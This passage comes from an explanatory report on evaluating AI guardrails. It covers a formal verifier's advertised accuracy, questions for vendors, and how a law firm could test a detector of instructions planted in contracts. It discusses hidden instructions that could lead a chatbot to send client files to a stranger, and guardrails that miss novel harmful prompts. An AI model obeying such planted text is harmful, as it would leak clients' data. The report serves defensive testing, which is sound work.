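Soundness could also hide the effect of length. If a longer rulebook leads to more duplicate variables and failed translations, the verifier will hold back more answers, so soundness may rise while recall falls towards zero. If the builder misses more of the rulebook's exceptions, wrong approvals may rise instead. AWS hasn't published a test on long rulebooks to show which effect is larger.

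The 1,689 decisions also provide less evidence than 1,689 independent decisions would. Each document supplied nearly ten answers on average, and one faulty rule could affect several of them. Each answer was checked three times, which mainly shows whether the verifier is consistent, so the ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers.

An and colleagues made 172 of the 186 wrong answers by altering correct ones. The other 14 were for the questions that the policies didn't answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with funeral costs. The correct answer is yes, if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. Deleting that condition would make a wrong answer that the verifier should classify as Satisfiable, and changing "yes" to "no" would make one that it should classify as Invalid. A chatbot might instead misread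 an income limit or combine the rules for two different benefits. An and colleagues acknowledge that their altered answers may not represent the errors that language models make.

The labels may also contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues had participants answer 80 of the questions after only brief training, and the participants scored 73% for exactly matching the reference answers and conditions. Some of the verifier's apparent errors and successes may therefore be disputable.

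### Where the advertised figure comes from

AWS gave no method for the 99% figure when it launched the product in August 2025. In the interview *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (Werner, 2026), Cook, an Amazon vice-president who co-wrote the paper, repeated the figure without describing a test. He also named correct translation into logic as one of the field's biggest challenges.

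Buliani and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the figure came from AWS's test of the system on ConditionalQA, in which over 99% of the answers it flagged as Valid were correctly flagged. That is a claim about precision, and they cite An and colleagues' paper for the details, but the paper gives a precision of 94.4%. Precision would exceed 99% only if at least nine of the ten approvals the paper counts as wrong were labelling mistakes.

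They may have confused precision with soundness. The November 2025 version of the paper makes this mistake easy because it describes soundness as the probability that content classified as valid is actually valid, which is the definition of precision. But its formula divides by all decisions. The later version clearly explains the difference between the two measures.

The results in the two versions are similar. In November, the team reported 13 wrong approvals across 522 answers, each checked three times, with 99.2% soundness, 92.6% precision and 15.6% recall. In that version, they described soundness above 99% as "unattainable by existing approaches", but they hadn't included LINC, which exceeded 99% when they added it later.

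AWS began advertising 99% accuracy three months before the November version of the paper appeared, so the figure may come from an earlier, unpublished test. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision could also exceed 99% for a customer whose chatbot is wrong less than about 8% of the time. Neither version reports a precision that high for AWS's verifier on ConditionalQA.

### Questions to ask a vendor

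A customer can learn more from a few specific questions than from a headline percentage.

1. **How many correct and wrong answers did the check approve, and how many did it hold back?** These four counts are enough to calculate every measure in this section. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* reports both kinds of error and traces their causes. In all 23 of its wrong approvals, the language model had changed the text before passing it to the checking program.
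2. **How often does the check reach a useful verdict?** Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, report precision together with coverage, the share of cases in which their method can verify an answer. High precision on 5% of cases would save very little work.
3. **How did the vendor count errors, timeouts and unreadable output?** If they count as answers held back, a less reliable product can have a higher soundness.
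4. **Where did the wrong answers come from?** Mistakes by a chatbot like the customer's are better evidence than altered answers. The vendor should also give the share of test answers that were wrong.
5. **How long were the documents, and what were the results for the longest ones?** An average over many short documents can hide poor performance on a few long ones.
6. **Who corrected the rules before the test, and had they seen the test questions?** The vendor should report results on new questions separately, along with the hours that the corrections took.
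7. **Which settings, product version and language does the figure apply to?** AWS supports only US English for its formal check.
8. **Does the check give the same verdict every time?** *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks contracts against a company's policies, repeated its test ten times. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97.0% of its decisions. Its score was 93.4% for a single run and 92.1% when a decision had to be right in all ten.
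9. **Can someone outside the company repeat the test?** ConditionalQA is public, but AWS has not released its altered version. Customers can use the product on their own documents, so they can run a test of their own, but they can't reproduce the 99.4%.

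## Designing a test that would justify trust

The law firm can test any of these checks on its own contracts. Suppose it wants to use its detector of planted instructions to choose which incoming contracts go straight to the chatbot and which a lawyer reads first.

### The decision and the tolerable error

Before running the test, the firm should write down how it will use the result, which errors it can tolerate and what counts as a pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this step first because the purpose of a test shapes every later choice. It was published by NAAIMES, the group of governments formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance covers tests of what models can do and excludes attempts to break safeguards, but its advice on data, settings and records also suits tests of guardrails.

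Suppose the firm receives 2,000 contracts a year and ten of them contain a planted instruction. A detector with 95% recall would miss one every two years, and one with 99% recall would miss one every ten. A false alarm rate of 1% would send about 20 harmless contracts a year to a lawyer, and a 5% rate would send about 100. The firm might settle on recall of at least 95% and a false alarm rate under 1%. One miss in two years may be too many if a single hidden instruction could make the chatbot send client files to a stranger.

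The pass mark also needs a rule for errors and unreadable verdicts. The simplest is to score each one by what the application then does with the document. Letting an unsafe contract through counts as a miss, and holding back a harmless one counts as a false alarm.

### Building the test documents

The firm should draw contracts at random from those it received in the past year, because hand-picked contracts are likely to be cleaner. It should use the original files, including the scanned pages and awkward tables. If the longest contracts run to 80,000 tokens, the firm could test at 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Cutting the same long contracts down to each shorter length keeps the subject matter constant, which Ronchetti's hallucination test didn't do. The firm should also test some contracts that were originally short, in case they differ from the shortened ones in other ways.

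Someone has to confirm that the contracts are harmless to begin with. At 250 words a minute, reading 60,000 words takes four hours, so 59 contracts of that length would take 236 hours. Using contracts that the firm's lawyers have already read closely takes much less time.

The tester then plants one labelled passage in each contract, at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. If the check splits documents, some passages should also span a split. The passages should vary in wording and in how obvious they are, and they should match the style of the surrounding contract. Two people should label each passage separately and settle any disagreement before the test rather than drop the disputed passages, which would make the test easier. Violations that appear only when two distant clauses are read together need a separate test set and separate results.

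The test should also run each passage both alone and repeated until it fills the input. Chen and colleagues used this control to separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length.

| Passage alone | Repeated to fill the input | Once in a long contract | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Any result | Missed | The check doesn't recognise the passage at any length |
| Found | Found | Missed | Dilution or position |
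| Found | Missed | Missed | Length itself, or unreadable output |

A detector that cuts off the end of a document would also produce the result in the middle row, because the part it reads still contains copies of the passage. The firm should run the marker trial first to rule out a cut. It should then test the passages by themselves, which costs almost nothing. If the detector misses 10% of them, the firm can stop there, because the detector is unlikely to find 95% in long contracts.

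The harmless documents should include both ordinary contracts and contracts that resemble unsafe ones, for example because they contain an instruction to disregard all earlier versions. The firm can use the ordinary contracts to estimate how many false alarms to expect in daily use, and the others to learn what sets the detector off. It should report the two groups separately, because a combined rate would depend on how many difficult contracts the tester happened to include. It also helps to plant harmless passages in the same contracts and positions as the unsafe ones. If the detector flags both kinds, it may be reacting to text that looks out of place.

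Every result needs a breakdown by length. If 90% of contracts are short and the detector finds 98% of the planted passages in them, its overall recall will be 95% even if it finds only 68% of those in the long ones. For each length, the report should give the numbers of unsafe documents found and missed, harmless documents passed and flagged, and errors.

The test documents should go through the whole application, from upload to the point where the chatbot either receives the text or doesn't. File conversion, a gateway or the error-handling code can each make the check fail even when the detector is good. NAAIMES advises starting with a small run to find such faults, and recording the model version, the provider and all the settings. It warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths, so results from one service may not apply to another.

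### Cases for formal and grounding checks

Each test case for a formal check consists of a question, an answer and the finding the check should produce. Most questions should depend on sections that are far apart. For example, a question about when the client can leave the service contract depends on clause 14.1 and Schedule 6. Each question needs a correct answer and a wrong one, preferably a mistake the chatbot has actually made. The tester should count both the wrong answers the check approves and the correct answers it holds back.

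As a control similar to running a passage alone, testers can build a second policy model from a short extract containing only the clauses a question depends on. If the verifier handles the question correctly with the extract but not with the full rulebook, the splitting and merging likely caused the error. If it fails with both, probably either the builder misread the clauses or the verifier misread the answer.

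The firm may not need to sample, because a rulebook has a limited number of exceptions and cross-references. If there are 40, the firm can test all 40. It should word each question in several ways, because users will and because the verifier translates each wording separately. If the firm asked 59 questions about Schedule 6, it would learn a lot about how the verifier translates questions but would test only one exception.

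A language model can restate the document as rules before the upload. With AWS's suggested prompt, the model also rates its confidence in each rule and marks rules that the document only implies. The low-confidence and implied rules are good candidates for extra test questions.

Testing a grounding check requires correct and wrong versions of answers whose evidence lies at different positions in the source. The wrong versions should include some that overlook a distant exception and some that wrongly say a contract has no clause on a subject.

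### How many cases

If a detector's true recall is r, it finds all of n planted passages with probability r^n. A detector with 95% recall would find 59 out of 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59), and a worse detector would do so even less often. Finding all 59 therefore supports a claim of at least 95% recall at 95% confidence.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
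| Recall of at least 90% | 29 unsafe documents |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 unsafe documents |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 unsafe documents |
| False alarm rate under 1% | 299 harmless documents |
| False alarm rate under 0.1% | 2,995 harmless documents |

When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick, rough upper limit on the likely error rate. By the same arithmetic, a verifier that approves none of 299 independent wrong answers probably approves fewer than 1% of wrong answers overall.

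Testing 59 cases at each of five lengths and five positions takes 1,475 documents. The five lengths add up to 155,000 tokens, so the documents contain about 46 million tokens in total (155,000 × 5 × 59). Processing them would take about two hours at 25 text units per second, the lowest rate AWS lists for its content filters. Filling the input with repeated passages adds 9 million tokens, and 299 harmless contracts of 80,000 tokens each add 24 million.

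This firm can't practically collect the 2,995 contracts in the last row of the table, since it would need a year and a half to receive that many, even counting contracts of any length. A company that checks a million documents a year could collect that many in about a day. It also has more reason to, since a false alarm rate of even 0.1% would give its staff 1,000 false alarms a year.

A pilot with ten cases in each cell of the grid needs only 250 documents and under 8 million tokens. A detector with 75% recall would find all ten passages in a cell only about 6% of the time, so a pilot of this size should reveal the large drops that Chen and colleagues measured. The final test needs new cases because the firm may have adjusted the detector to do well on the pilot.

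### When the detector misses some

Even a good detector often fails a test that allows no misses. A detector with 99% recall has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 passages. Over the whole grid, it would miss about 15 passages and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing none. Allowing a few misses makes good detectors more likely to pass, but the test then needs more cases to support the same claim.

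| Misses allowed | Cases for 95% recall | Chance that a detector with 99% recall passes | Cases for 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 1,049 |

The firm has to choose a row in advance. If it plans for 59 cases but adds 34 more after one miss, to reach the 93 in the second row, a detector with exactly 95% recall would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that figure.

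If the firm planned for no misses but the detector missed two of the 59, the result still supports a weaker claim of about 90% recall. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, describes an exact method for calculating confidence limits when failures are few. In its example, 4 defective items out of 20 give a defect rate of 20%, with a 90% confidence interval of 7% to 40%. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal curve, gives a margin of zero when there are no misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

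The tester should read every passage that the detector missed. The misses may have something in common, such as being near the end or inside a table, and the firm may be able to fix the cause. But once it changes a threshold or segment size in response, those 59 cases are part of the tuning data and can't also serve as the final test. NAAIMES describes mixing tuning and test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests using a few items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. The firm therefore needs to set aside enough final cases to support its claim before it tunes anything.

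Choosing the best cells after seeing the results is another way to pass by luck. If recall were exactly 95% in all 25 cells, the chance that at least one would show no misses would be 71%. *evalci*, a 2026 software library for comparing test results, corrects for this by adjusting for every comparison made, including those the user might have left out. The firm can avoid the correction by deciding in advance to test lengths from shortest to longest, stop at the first failure, and claim only the lengths that passed before it.

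### Several tests on one contract

The calculations above assume the cases are independent. If the tester plants five passages in one contract, a detector that gives one verdict per document provides only one result. The test is also easier than usual, because the detector needs to find only one of the five passages.

Planting the five passages one at a time gives five results, but all five come from the same contract. If the software can't read the file properly, it will probably miss all five passages. If the contract already contains something the detector reacts to, it may flag all five versions without detecting any of the planted passages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one text. When the results in a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation.

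*GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models' cultural values, gives the standard formula for situations between these extremes. The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent cases. The table applies this to 12 contracts with five test versions each, or 60 cases.

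| Correlation within a contract | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Recall supported if the detector misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 33 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 86% |
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 78% |

If the detector finds all 60 passages, the correlation can't be estimated from the results, so it is safer to count 12 cases. If it misses some, statistical software can account for the grouping. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) presents a way to do this for recall, precision and similar measures, and its simulations show that methods which ignore the grouping understate the uncertainty. The method excludes scores of exactly 0% or 100%, though, and *GYROval* mentions a common minimum of about 50 groups for methods of this type. A firm with 12 long contracts can't make up for that with statistics, but it could add long contracts from companies'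 public filings, although these may differ from its own.

The grid raises the same issue if the firm reuses its 59 contracts and passages at all five positions. Reusing them makes positions easier to compare, and the 59 cases within each cell are still independent. But the 295 combined results at each length may be equivalent to as few as 59 independent ones. With 295 different contracts and passages, the firm could allow up to eight misses at each length and still claim 95% average recall. It would still need to report recall at each position, because 80% in the middle and 100% at the other four averages 96%.

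Running the same documents repeatedly doesn't add independent cases either. Ten runs of 59 contracts give 590 results, which show how consistent the detector is on those 59. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar items. A firm that wants to rely on the detector for next year's contracts needs an estimate of accuracy on the wider set, which has wider margins of error because it accounts for which items were chosen for the test.

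### Public benchmarks and new cases

A guardrail can do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same or very similar examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

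The two figures aren't directly comparable, because over a third of the public prompts were harmless and nearly all of the new ones were harmful. But this difference explains little of the drop, since Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The small size of the new set also explains little of it, since the margin of error is only about 8 points.

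The cause is less certain. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove the guardrail had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts were also less explicit, and they may lean towards types Young expected guardrails to miss. Two other guardrails lost only 7 and 10 points, but they wrongly flagged roughly a third of harmless prompts, so they may have held up partly by flagging more prompts of every kind. Among the nine guardrails Young compared, the one that came first on the public prompts came fifth on the new ones, so a buyer who looked only at the public score would have been misled.

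Public comparisons also use very short texts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran current guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public collections. Chen and colleagues give the average prompt lengths in those collections as 75, 28 and 8 words. The overall average is therefore about 38 words, and all the prompts together contain less text than five 80,000-token contracts. The comparison can help rule out guardrails that fail on short prompts or raise too many false alarms, but it can't show which ones work on a contract.

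The firm should therefore write its own passages and keep them private, including from the vendor if possible. If a provider may train its models on the text customers submit, the test will gradually lose its value. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST took a similar approach to AI models in general in July 2026, when it began testing them on datasets their developers can't see. Outside researchers and specialists can contribute a dataset and have NIST test leading models on it, which might suit a professional body with a collection of long documents.

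### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the system the firm tested. The firm should repeat the test when the guardrail, its threshold, the gateway, the file converter or the provider's input limit changes. It should also repeat the test when the documents change, for example because it starts accepting contracts in another language. If a rulebook changes, the firm should rerun every question, including those about sections that nobody edited.

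NAAIMES warns that providers may alter how they serve a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. Running a fixed set of perhaps 20 documents every week can give early warning of unannounced changes, though the set is too small to show that nothing has changed. If the detector misses passages it has always found, or its scores shift, the firm can rerun the full test.

When a vendor replaces a model, the firm wants to know whether the new one is noticeably worse. Hong and colleagues describe a noninferiority test for this purpose. The user decides how large a loss would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a loss of that size. Suppose the firm could accept a loss of up to 3 points in recall and runs both versions on the same 300 contracts, each with one planted passage. The old version finds 285 passages, including nine that the new one misses. The new version finds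 282, including six that the old one misses.

The new version's recall is 1 point lower, but the loss could be as large as 3.1 points given the margin of error, so the firm can't yet accept it. If a test of 600 contracts gave the same proportions, the largest plausible loss would be 2.5 points, and the new version would pass. Finding no statistically significant difference between two versions is much weaker evidence, because a small test can easily miss a large loss.

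### Reviewing live decisions

Contracts change, and the people who plant instructions will change their methods too. In a March 2026 report, NIST describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world use as well as test them beforehand.

Staff will review the contracts that the detector flags, and their decisions will show how many of the flags were correct. Any planted instructions the detector misses are in the contracts that passed, which nobody reviews, so the firm also needs to check a random sample of those. But misses are rare, and the contracts take a long time to read. If one of about 1,970 passed contracts contains a planted instruction, a sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of including it. Reading 299 long contracts and finding nothing would show that fewer than 1% of passed contracts are unsafe, but it would take about 1,200 hours. The result would also be of little use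 to this firm, because only 0.5% of its contracts are unsafe even before the detector checks them.

Planted cases are a cheaper way to keep measuring recall. The firm can send five new test contracts a month through the live application under a dummy client's name, for a total of 60 a year. If the detector finds all 60, the firm can support a claim of 95% average recall for the year, as long as the contracts and passages are all different. The firm must keep the test contracts out of real clients' files.

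The firm can also run a stronger, slower check on a random sample of passed contracts and have a lawyer read only the passages it flags. This will find some of the detector's misses, but not those that the stronger check also misses. It makes sense to sample long contracts more heavily, because detection is weakest there, but the firm then has to weight the results. If it samples one in ten long contracts and one in a hundred short ones, each miss found in a long contract represents about ten misses, and each one found in a short contract represents about a hundred.

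Lawyers also miss things. The firm can test how far to rely on their findings by adding a few contracts with planted passages to the sample, without telling them which ones.

### Documents longer than the tested length

Results at 80,000 tokens are a poor guide to performance on a longer document, such as a 130,000-token contract, because detection can hold steady over a wide range of lengths and then drop. In Chen and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-safeguard lost 5 points of unsafe recall as texts grew from 256 to 16,384 words, then 10 more when the length doubled to 32,768. PolyGuard lost 17 points between 256 and 16,384 words and another 24 when the length doubled.

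The application should count the tokens before the check runs and hold back any contract longer than the tested maximum. A lawyer can then read the contract, or the software can split it into parts that are each within the tested range. Splitting is acceptable only if the firm has also tested it on whole contracts of about the same length. If several contracts over the maximum arrive each month, extending the test grid to cover them is worthwhile.

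The firm also needs a rule for lengths between two tested points. For a contract of 60,000 tokens, it should assume the worse of the results at 40,000 and 80,000. That will usually be the result at 80,000, but in Chen and colleagues' study, NemotronGuard V2 did better at 32,768 words than at 4,096.

A software update can disable the length rule, because the rule is part of the application. The weekly set should therefore include one document just over the limit, which the application should hold back every time.
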